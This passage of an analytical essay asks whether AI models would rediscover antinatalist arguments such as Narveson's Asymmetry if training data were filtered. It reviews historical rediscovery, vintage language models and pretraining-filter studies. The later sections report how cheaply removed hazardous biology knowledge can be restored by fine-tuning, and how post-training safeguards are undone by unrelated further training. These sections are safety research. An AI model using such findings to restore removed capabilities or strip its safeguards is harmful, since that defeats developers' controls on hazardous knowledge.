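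Independent discovery is hard to establish. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identified 64 papers reporting simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of them the same authors had published their findings more than once, leaving 34 from people who had worked separately. Even separate groups may share hints. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) describes how half-formed ideas spread as gossip until they reach someone ready to act on them, who may not remember having heard them. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found from citation data that breakthroughs come in multiples, but that the discoveries within a multiple are not independent.

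Philosophers read and talk about each other's work at least as much as physicists do, so a modern author should count as having reached an argument independently only if he had probably not read it and was not working among people who had.

### The modern authors

Jan Narveson reached the Asymmetry independently. He was answering a complaint about utilitarianism, and his 1967 paper is the earliest work that philosophers generally cite for both halves of the claim. Hermann Vetter started from Narveson's two duties and added that no parent can rule out having an unhappy child, so his argument from risk counts as a derivation but not as an independent rediscovery.

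Häyry and Sukenick credit Matti Häyry with completing the English-language case for antinatalism in 2004, when he argued that the mere risk of a bad life makes having children irrational and immoral. Vetter had made much the same argument 35 years earlier. If Häyry did not know Vetter's paper, he reached the argument independently, but both started from Narveson's idea, which Häyry had restated in 1994.

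David Benatar has held antinatalist views since childhood, so he may well have reached the conclusion before he read any philosophy on the subject. The argument he published in 1997 is less clearly independent, because philosophers had by then been discussing the Asymmetry for thirty years, and Benatar treats it as one of the judgements that his table explains.

A year later, Christoph Fehige argued in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) that creating a desire and satisfying it is no better than never creating it, while creating a desire and frustrating it is worse. This implies that a life with one frustrated desire and a thousand satisfied ones is worse than no life. The result is close to Benatar's, with desires in place of pleasures and pains. Even if the two men worked separately, both wrote in a field that Narveson and Derek Parfit had shaped.

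The best case of someone reaching these arguments independently is Julio Cabrera, an Argentinian philosopher who moved to Brazil. By his own account in *Between two deaths* (Cabrera 2011), he worked on logic and semantics from 1967 to 1979 and wrote no philosophy about the value of life. He developed his "negative ethics" in Brazil during the 1980s, published it in 1989 and expanded it in a Spanish book in 1996. That book had not come out in English by 2011, so Benatar is unlikely to have drawn on it. Cabrera builds his case largely by arguing against Heidegger and Camus. He complains that Camus asked whether life is worth continuing but never whether it is worth starting. In the 1996 book he also argues against contemporaries such as Jürgen Habermas and R. M. Hare.

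Cabrera's main argument is that dying begins at birth, because to live is to wear out, and that a person who is wearing out in a crowded world can't avoid hurting other people. He says parents know this will happen to their child before they know anything else about the child. He adds that they can't have the child for the child's own sake, so they are using it. This argument doesn't weigh pleasure against pain.

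When Cabrera later read Benatar, he agreed that life is as bad as Benatar says but rejected the table. In *Quality of Human life and Non-existence* (Cabrera, 2011), he objects that Benatar changes what he means by a "possible being" halfway through. For pain, Benatar imagines the person who would have existed and asks what would be good for them. For pleasure, he points out that nobody exists. If Benatar used either idea throughout, the two rows would match. Cabrera also denies that people share the judgements the table is supposed to explain. He argues that childless couples face so much disapproval that having children looks like a duty, and that somebody who had hoped to build an amusement park on an empty island could easily feel sorry for the visitors who will never enjoy it.

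Cabrera counts as evidence that a trained philosopher can reach antinatalism without starting from the English-language debate about the Asymmetry. His case is not evidence that such a person will reach the Asymmetry itself, because he didn't find it convincing when he saw it. He is also not fully independent of the older tradition, since anyone who works on existentialism will have encountered Schopenhauer's work.

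One modern argument does have a longer history. In 1999 Seana Shiffrin argued that procreation is legitimate only with the future child's consent, which nobody can obtain. Seneca had remarked in the first century that nobody would accept life if they could judge it first. Kurnig wrote that children would have protested against their creation if they could have. While he was a logician, Cabrera wrote a story in which an unborn being learns what human life is like and declines it. Some of these authors had surely read some of the others, and only Shiffrin built a careful argument, but the basic idea seems to occur to people fairly often.

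People who reached these arguments independently are very hard to find after 2006, when Benatar published his book. The University of Cape Town lists the published replies to him, including a special issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*.

### Short to state, slow to find

By this count, therefore, only one person reached the Asymmetry independently, in 1967, from premises that the Greeks already had. This is odd because the idea takes only two sentences to state and several people came close to it. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that having a child without a fair prospect of feeding and educating it is a moral crime. This is roughly the first half of the Asymmetry, but Mill did not add the second half, that there is nothing wrong with failing to have a child who would flourish. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a utilitarian should want the population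 size that makes total happiness greatest, which is the rival view.

In a parallel from technology, the blogger Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, notes that the science behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before Charles Townes thought of combining it. Potter suspects that such waits are common. The length of an argument measures how much work it takes to check, but finding it also requires somebody to combine its particular premises, out of an enormous number of possible combinations, and notice that the result is interesting.

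The gaps were much shorter once somebody had put the key premise into print:

| Starting point | Next step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday duties about misery (ancient) | Narveson's Asymmetry (1967) | Over 2,000 years |
| Popper's principle about suffering (1945) | Smart's reply about destroying the human race (1958) | 13 years |
| Narveson's two duties (1967) | Vetter's case against having children (1969) | 2 years |
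| Narveson's two duties (1967) | Benatar's table (1997) | 30 years |

The first gap probably makes these arguments look harder to reach than they are. For most of those 2,000 years, couples had little control over whether they had children, and no philosopher was trying to work out how many people a moral theory requires, so Merton's second condition, attention, was missing. Häyry and Sukenick connect the revival of the subject in the 1960s with reliable contraception, safer abortion and the prospect of assisted reproduction, all of which made procreation look like a decision. But lack of attention can't explain all of the delay, since 93 years passed between Sidgwick's question and Narveson's answer.

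The record may also be missing earlier discoveries. The Catholic Church persecuted the Cathars out of existence, and Häyry and Sukenick even read the history of Western philosophy as a series of efforts to suppress antinatalist ideas. Cabrera found that people thought him morbid if he presented his view seriously and assumed he was joking if he used humour. Some people must have had such thoughts and kept them to themselves. Censorship seems less likely to have hidden the Asymmetry, since that claim doesn't by itself imply that people should stop having children, and Narveson, who published it, was not an antinatalist.

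For filtering, this evidence bears mainly on the second of the four stages, deriving the argument unprompted. A user who asks a model whether it is wrong to have children directs it to a question that people overlooked for most of history. The model may then derive the argument in minutes, though humanity took millennia. A model preparing a tax return is more like the many intelligent people before 1967 who knew all the premises but were thinking about something else.

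### What the human record leaves open about AI

An AI may lack the reasons people had to look for these ideas. Smallpox blinded al-Ma'arri when he was four, and he wrote that reflecting on his suffering made him blame his father. Cicero's remark may come from grief over a death in his family. The Gnostics wanted to free the soul from matter, and some early Christians expected the world to end soon. Someone with no body and no fear of death might never look for these ideas. But most people have or want children, which gives them a strong motive to dismiss such ideas quickly, and an AI may lack that motive too.

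Most people who met the idea rejected it, but they did so with parents, friends and often children in mind, so their reaction is a poor guide to how a machine would respond. The idea has also been harder to pass on among humans than most ideas, because couples who accept it have no children to teach it to.

The largest difference is that a widely used AI might go through more lines of reasoning in a week than all the philosophers in history. Merton described a scientific genius as equivalent to many lesser scientists, because it would take all of them to rediscover what the genius found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line of reasoning has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the Asymmetry unprompted. Over three million independent lines, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%, so the AI would be almost certain to reach an argument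 that people have rarely reached on their own.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that copies of one model are independent. They share the same training, so their results would be more alike than those of three million strangers. They may all miss the argument for the same reason, or all find it once the right topic comes up.

The effect of a discovery also depends on whether it is passed on. Merton pointed out that scientists often publish findings that nobody notices, and these have no effect until someone else makes them again. If one copy of a model works out the Asymmetry in a conversation that nobody keeps, the other copies are no closer to it. But if the copies share notes, or the conversation ends up in the next model's training text, the others don't need to rediscover it.

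## What models trained only on older text can and cannot rediscover

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. It allows the most direct test of rederivation, because researchers can check whether it produces an idea first published after that date. The best-known version of this test, often called the Einstein test, comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He asks whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

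General relativity is far harder to derive than the Asymmetry, which takes four lines. A model that passed the Einstein test could almost certainly find the Asymmetry if someone asked it the right question, and even one that failed might find it.

### What talkie can do

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest vintage model they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that date because American copyright had expired on everything earlier. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computing, to separate the effect of old text from the effect of size.

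Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests. About half of the gap disappears when the team leaves out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect the rest comes from the subjects the old text covers and from scanning errors. In their experiments, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text people typed by hand, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

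Their closest approach to a rederivation test used programming. Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, so a vintage model should never have seen any code. The team showed vintage models of several sizes a few Python functions, then gave them new problems and 100 attempts at each. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their modern twins, but they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting success, Talkie was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to make the function that decodes the message. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions.

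The change from "is it wrong to create a miserable person?" to "is it wrong not to create a happy one?" is about as small as the one talkie made. But talkie had a prompt that specified the decoding function, examples to copy from and 100 attempts. The experiment shows that a weak model can sometimes take a short step when somebody directs it to, which is much easier than taking the step unprompted.

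In April 2026 the team was training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. It seems the team had not done so by early December. The team also estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be several years behind the best systems of 2026, and the objection to filtering is about capable systems.

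### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis (2026) is a more literal attempt at the Einstein test. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then gave it observations from the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity. Its near misses included a statement that light consists of definite quantities of energy and, in another answer, a suggestion that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla judged the model too small to reason properly and saw only glimpses of intuition in it.

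Even this verdict may be too generous. Hla knew which observations had turned out to matter, and picking them out from all the unexplained results of the nineteenth century was a large part of the original achievement. The old text also contained some of the right words. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so a model that vaguely repeats Newton can look as if it is anticipating Einstein. Anyone who tests a vintage model on antinatalism will have the same problem, because a model that calls life a misfortune may only be repeating Schopenhauer.

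### Moral opinions from 1930

Physics and programming are poor guides to moral argument. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because it compares talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. The study tested whether talking to a model trained on text from 1930 or earlier would weaken people's belief that morality has declined, and found that it did. Among participants who talked to talkie, the average rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale.

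To prepare for this experiment, the researchers had both models complete sentences about 12 practices, including contraception, the death penalty, euthanasia, interracial marriage, and paid work for married women. They sampled each model 25 times per sentence and generally used the side it took most often. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 practices. For example, Talkie called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable" and interracial marriage "unsuccessful".

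The models differ less in general than the figure of 10 out of 12 suggests. The researchers looked for contested questions, and they drew four of the 12 from survey questions on which American opinion had shifted a lot. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so they restricted it to answers that took one.

Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls first conducted between the mid-1930s and 1969. Talkie's answers matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight. Yakura and colleagues treat this as a check on whether talkie sounds like its period, not as a forecast, because Gallup had not begun polling by 1930. The check is weak because coin tosses would match five or more of the eight about 36% of the time. If GPT-5.5's answers roughly represent educated opinion today, talkie's clearly did not predict it.

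The conversations are more revealing than the scores. Participants often asked talkie about the rights of women and racial minorities, then pointed out that its judgements about particular groups contradicted the equality it endorsed in the abstract. The step from "people are equal" to "these people are equal" is as short as any in the derivation of the Asymmetry, and authors such as Mary Wollstonecraft and Frederick Douglass had taken it in print long before 1931. Talkie reproduced both the principle and its denial from its training text, as many people did in 1930. This suggests that a model can have every premise of a short moral argument without drawing the conclusion, even when its training text contains that conclusion.

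However, talkie is bad at reasoning. It took the phrase "to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth. When the researchers had it continue a verdict with the word "because", it restated the verdict as the reason. When they told it to avoid circular reasoning, it copied words from the instruction into its answers, which were still circular. A stronger model trained on the same text might well notice the contradiction about equality, so talkie's failure to do so is weak evidence of what such a model would do with the premises of antinatalism.

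### Whether later text has leaked in

When a vintage model produces a later idea, researchers have to show that the idea was not in its training data. This is difficult because old books acquire new introductions, libraries record the wrong dates, and modern scanning software sometimes inserts modern facts into the text it transcribes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch anachronisms, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. It also had some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

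Asking the model questions does not reveal what later text has leaked into its training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answer was that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Anyone who saw only that answer would conclude that the filter had worked.

Researchers have therefore developed less direct checks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff of 1913, and tests it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures the probability the model gives to the words in a description of each event. This probability begins to fall around the cutoff and stays lower afterwards, as expected if most later text is missing. Another check uses questions about the events, and a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests that later text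 leaked into the training data.

Rising surprise at text about later years does not prove that a model's training data contains no later text, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows with a model of classical Chinese. Its test uses histories that scholars compiled after 1840 but that cover events year by year from well before then. Surprise rose for the later years, but it also rose in other models trained on old text, including one whose training collection contained the test work itself. The test measures how much text about a given year a model was trained on, so a model trained on a little text about 1900 can still look as if it was trained on none.

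Ideas are harder to check for than events, which a filter can find by searching for names and dates. One paragraph in the introduction to a reprint could convey all of the Asymmetry without including a name or date.

Post-training can also leak modern ideas into a vintage model. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They concede that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and an earlier, smaller version answered in lists afterwards. Modern models have been trained on Narveson's and Benatar's arguments, so one that rated a vintage model's essays on ethics could reward each small move towards the Asymmetry without anyone intending it.

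### Removing one idea instead of an era

A cutoff date removes much more than the idea researchers want to test, which weakens the model. Researchers could instead take a modern model and try to hide only that idea from it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. Removing the terms doesn't reliably hide the idea, since a model that has read the solution may still recognise the problem.

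*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more thorough method. Researchers would make a trained model forget a result and everything that would reveal it, then test whether the model could rederive the result from permitted starting points. The method suits mathematics, where people can agree on a list of axioms. It would be awkward to apply to the Asymmetry, because the model would also have to forget the everyday duties behind it. Others have suggested training a model on text that never mentions consciousness, to see whether it would describe inner experience anyway. That would be difficult for a similar reason, since nearly all fiction describes what people feel.

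Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests testing models on discoveries too recent for them to have read about, without altering their training text. The tests would measure, among other things, whether models can make general proposals from tiny hints. Researchers could test a strong model this way without worrying that it had already read the answer, but only on new ideas. They couldn't use the method for an argument published in 1967, though they could use it for a new argument of about the same length.

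### Whether models can make conceptual leaps

Some researchers doubt that language models of any size could pass the Einstein test. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new idea that would explain a surprising result. Zahavy grants that models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but argues that they lack the means for abduction.

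Zahavy's argument relies on how Einstein found general relativity. When Einstein started, Newton's theory agreed with almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein started by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy thinks this leap depended on imagining physical sensations, which a model trained on text can't do. But he thinks a current model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if it were given Einstein's assumptions.

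*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises several replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum theory. Farmer argues that one kind of abduction, recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, doesn't require a body. Einstein's insight may have been of this kind.

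Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter and radiation exchange energy only in fixed units. On their account, he was responding to a contradiction, because classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. He did not need to imagine any sensations. They conclude that making such leaps doesn't require a body, but that models still can't make them because being wrong has no physical consequences for models.

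Planck is a good counterexample to Zahavy, but Balani and Panda's theory is less convincing. They claim that Planck had no body of data to compress into a formula, but *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) classes his early radiation formula with Kepler's laws, as mathematics that fitted the data before anyone could explain it. It is also hard to see why a reasoner should have to suffer the consequences of a contradiction to notice it.

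Luciano Floridi and colleagues, whom Balani and Panda also discuss, raise the more serious worry that a model can produce what looks like a new hypothesis by recombining the many finished explanations in human writing. Plausible answers are therefore weak evidence of reasoning, and so are Hla's near misses. This worry matters less for filtering, because a developer who wants to keep an argument out of a model's output won't care whether the model reasoned its way to it or assembled it from fragments.

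The Asymmetry is much easier to rederive than general relativity. The only leap in its derivation is the principle that a wrong act must fail some actual person, and the rest is deduction. Narveson also set out to answer a complaint about utilitarianism, which gave him the kind of error signal that Einstein lacked. Smart's reply to Popper needed no leap, since he only worked out what a published principle implied. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences, though he holds that abstract subjects need leaps of their own. Even if he is right about physics, that gives little reason to expect a model to miss these arguments.

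Shalyt and colleagues list AI discoveries of new solutions and new equations, but put a question mark where an AI-made mathematical framework would go. They think AI systems lack the ability to ask the right questions or invent the right principles. This weakness matters more here because somebody had to ask the right question before the Asymmetry could be formulated, even though it doesn't require a new framework.

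### How training text affects discovery

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment in place of the argument about leaps. Its theory starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 10 of them were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10%. Similarly, a training set with many facts that appear only once has probably missed many other facts. If a model's probabilities match its training text, statements it has never read should therefore make up a similar share of its output.

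Some of those statements will be true discoveries, and others will be false. The ratio depends on how likely the candidates are to be true. If a typical candidate at the edge of current knowledge has a 10% chance of being true, the model will produce one discovery for every nine falsehoods.

To test the theory, the researchers trained two open models to name chemical compounds with specified properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. They tested the models on compounds that entered a public database later, and counted only exact matches. The models discovered more compounds as the share of one-time combinations rose. They also discovered more when given longer to reason, but the training data still had an effect. A similar experiment with DNA sequences had the same result.

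This confirms that models can produce true statements they have never read, but naming another compound is closer to completing a pattern than to finding a moral principle. The false candidates do have a counterpart in ethics, namely principles that sound like Narveson's but don't yield the Asymmetry. A model that proposed principles freely would presumably produce many of these.

Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse at finding compounds, however many one-off examples they had seen. This is the most relevant result for filtering because it suggests that discovery in a subject depends on having read about that subject. If the same holds for ethics, removing everything about whether to have children would make the Asymmetry harder to find, but removing only antinatalist essays would leave the model with plenty to work from.

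### AI proofs of open problems

During this dispute, AI systems were settling famous open problems in mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, says roughly that if a transformation given by polynomial formulas stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, then other polynomial formulas can reverse it. AI also helped construct a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that breaks down after a finite time. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that both results appeared while they were working on their paper.

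Like the Asymmetry, the Jacobian counterexample was hard to find. Mathematicians failed to find one for 87 years, even though it consists of explicit formulas that can be checked with routine algebra. It is strong evidence against the idea that models can only find what people have already found. People also took a long time to find anti-human arguments, but that is not a good reason to think AI won't find them.

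Still, these results don't show that a model would rederive a filtered argument. The models had read the mathematical literature, including decades of partial results and failed attempts on the same problems. People also chose the problems. Akhil Mathew, for example, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, who worked on it with the model. Mathematicians can also check proposed counterexamples and discard those that fail, so a system can try an enormous number of them. Moral principles have no comparable test, because people can only check them against their own judgments about particular cases.

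Vintage models were not trained on the arguments about procreation, but they are too weak to be a fair test. The models that solve open problems are strong enough, but they were trained on those arguments. The mathematical results are better evidence about the first of the four stages, being able to derive the argument. It is hard to believe that a system that can refute the Jacobian conjecture could not produce a four-line argument about having children once somebody had asked the question. Neither kind of evidence is much help in estimating how often a model would produce the argument while doing something else.

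### A test with no text after 1966

A better test would train a strong model on a corpus that ends in 1966, the year before Narveson published the Asymmetry. The corpus would still include Schopenhauer's pessimism and Smart's reply to Popper, so the test could cover only the Asymmetry and the arguments that people later built on it, such as Vetter's argument from risk and Benatar's table, rather than anti-human arguments in general.

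The prompts should give hints of increasing strength, because a single question would mix up the ability to find the argument with the tendency to look for it:

| Hint | Example of a prompt | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| None | Summarise a report on housing and population | The model derives the argument unprompted |
| Subject | Write an essay on the ethics of having children | The model needs only the topic |
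| Cases | Compare having a child certain to suffer with not having a child certain to be happy | The model can find a principle that explains both verdicts |
| Principle | Work out what follows if a wrong act must fail some actual person | The model can do the deduction |

The objection to filtering is most plausible in the bottom two rows. The top row matters most for a deployed system, and it needs the most runs. If the argument never appears in 3,000 runs, researchers can be about 95% confident that it appears in fewer than one run in 1,000. A widely used product could still produce it many times a day.

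A model's failure to rediscover the Asymmetry would mean little unless the same model could find other ideas of similar difficulty. Researchers could also test it on moral arguments published soon after the cutoff that don't concern whether people should exist. Philippa Foot's runaway tram, whose driver can steer it towards one person instead of five, dates from 1967. Peter Singer's comparison between ignoring a distant famine and walking past a drowning child dates from 1972. If the model found neither argument, it would be too weak. If it found both but missed the Asymmetry, the Asymmetry would be harder to rediscover than its length suggests.

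People who don't know where the answers came from should grade them. They would receive answers from the vintage model, its modern twin and human writers in random order, with a rule fixed in advance about what counts. An answer should have to include both halves of the Asymmetry and a reason that doesn't merely restate them. A lament about the misery of life should score nothing. Old-fashioned prose would reveal which answers came from the vintage model, so a person should first rewrite all the answers in the same plain style. A modern model shouldn't do this because it might complete a half-finished argument.

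The researchers would need to check for leaks of the idea itself as well as leaks of later events. They could compare the probability the model assigns to passages from Narveson's 1967 paper with the probability it assigns to passages on other subjects that he and his contemporaries wrote at about the same time. Unusually high probabilities for the key sentences would suggest that the model had been trained on them. The researchers should not use modern models in post-training, either as judges or as conversation partners.

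Strength is the hardest requirement to meet. Most text from 1931 to 1966 is harder to obtain legally than the text talkie learned from, because much of it is still under copyright. Even a corpus that included all of it would be small by current standards. Researchers could partly compensate by training the model further on logic and mathematics problems, which would improve its reasoning without teaching it moral philosophy.

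There appears to be no published test of this kind for the Asymmetry or any other anti-human argument. A rough version would be easy to run, since talkie's weights are public and its 1930 cutoff excludes Popper's principle and Smart's reply as well as the Asymmetry. Talkie would probably fail, which would be only weak evidence about stronger models. If it succeeded with only the subject as a hint, and the researchers could rule out a leak, that would be better evidence for the objection than anything now available.

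## How lasting the gaps are when data is filtered before training

A cutoff date removes everything people wrote after it, but a developer can also remove a single subject from modern text. Several teams have trained models on text filtered this way and then tried to restore what was missing. They worked on scientific subjects, where filtering leaves real gaps. Removing an argument about whether people should have children may not leave the same kind of gap.

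### Removing hazardous biology

The strongest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon, without weakening its other abilities.

Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers. The second is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that estimates whether a flagged document is really about the hazardous subjects. About 92% of documents never reach the classifier, and the whole filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The team also tried a stronger version that skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents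 from the main pretraining text and 9.36% from a shorter final phase of higher-quality text.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, about half the size of talkie, on 550 billion tokens each. These are the scores of the unfiltered model and the one with the stronger filter:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choosing among four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
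| Hazardous biology, rating each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

The first row probably understates the gap, because multiple-choice questions contain clues. On the original version of the biology test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question, but some clues may remain. The filtered model does no better than guessing when it rates each answer separately and so can't compare them. The small loss in general knowledge almost disappeared when the team used the classifier in the final phase.

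O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the removed biology knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the removed knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt.

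The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the missing papers to contain errors, and mixed these false versions into the final phase of training. This did not reliably help, and on some tests the models did better at hazardous biology than models trained on filtered text alone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the tests. Replacing antinatalist essays with deliberately bad ones may also backfire.

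### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is imprecise, since a page about something else may contain one dangerous paragraph. Models can learn from such short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject.

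To label every token in a huge collection of text, they first found 600 internal features of an existing model that respond to medical content. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that needed little enough compute to run on the whole collection. One version of the filter replaces each medical token with a blank. Another leaves the token in place as context but never trains the new model to predict it.

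When medical tokens were blanked out of its training data, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, but about as well as unfiltered models on subjects far from medicine. Their free-form answers were often fluent nonsense, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

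Filtering also had more effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The subjects they could remove were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They suggest that a small model predicts specialist text mostly using general knowledge of language, which it can learn from other text. A larger unfiltered model also learns the specialist content itself, which a filtered model of the same size can't get from the remaining text.

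Results from outside language support this explanation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on protein sequences with and without viral ones. Scaling up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters made the models better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models got 99% of this improvement on ordinary proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. Other proteins contain some of the information about viral ones, but far from all of it.

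### How cheaply the gaps close

The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found is high compared with that of other safeguards, but not in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens in their test equal about 0.05% of the original training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could undo the filter with less than $100 of computing. Restoring their own largest protein model cost between $47 and $79.

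O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of further training can easily run thousands. They expect finding suitable text to be the real obstacle. Their biology papers came from a larger collection of tests and documents, which also covers subjects such as cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to create. From this they guess that collecting good text could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and truly dangerous documents may be harder to collect. Antinatalism doesn't present this obstacle, since anyone who wanted to teach a filtered model the argument could buy Benatar's book.

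Two other experiments differ widely in how much text it took to close the gap. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. It needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, equal to more than half the biology in the full collection. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training text of a one-billion-parameter model, which caught up on medical papers after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

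Part of the difference may be that Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that closed the gap fastest. Both teams also measured how well the models predict text, and a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their wording without learning much medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi made the gap last longer by using the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The billion-parameter model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, some 20 times as many, and lost little general ability. A developer could try this with antinatalist essays, but much of what they say about pain and children also appears in text the developer wants to keep, so the training could also make the model worse at predicting that text.

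### Facts and dispositions

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. Those teams concluded that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

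O'Brien and colleagues think this is true only of what they call propensities (dispositions, in the sense used here), such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic, but scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes it. They offer this as a hypothesis that fits the results so far and haven't tested it directly.

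Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They suspect their results extend to filtering for misalignment, including the removal of stories about misbehaving AI, but they did not test this either. One of their findings suggests caution. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, and the model with medical tokens blanked out was about twice as likely to refuse medical questions as the unfiltered model. Their explanation is that the filtered model only had to distinguish words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. It was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, since the two were equally unfamiliar.

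Toxic text offers no such shortcut because it consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless text. Antinatalist arguments also use ordinary words. A question about a rare drug would look strange to a model that had never read a medical paper, but "Is it fair to have a child who might suffer?" would look like thousands of other questions about fairness, children and suffering, even to a model trained without antinatalist arguments. A developer therefore couldn't rely on the question looking unfamiliar to make the filtered model handle it carefully.

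### Where an argument falls

An argument doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. Antinatalist writing includes many precise facts that appear in few documents, such as the year Benatar's book came out (2006), what he put in each cell of his table, and who named the Asymmetry (McMahan). If the hypothesis is right, filtering should remove these facts about as well as it removes virology. A model trained without the literature would probably do badly on a quiz about it.

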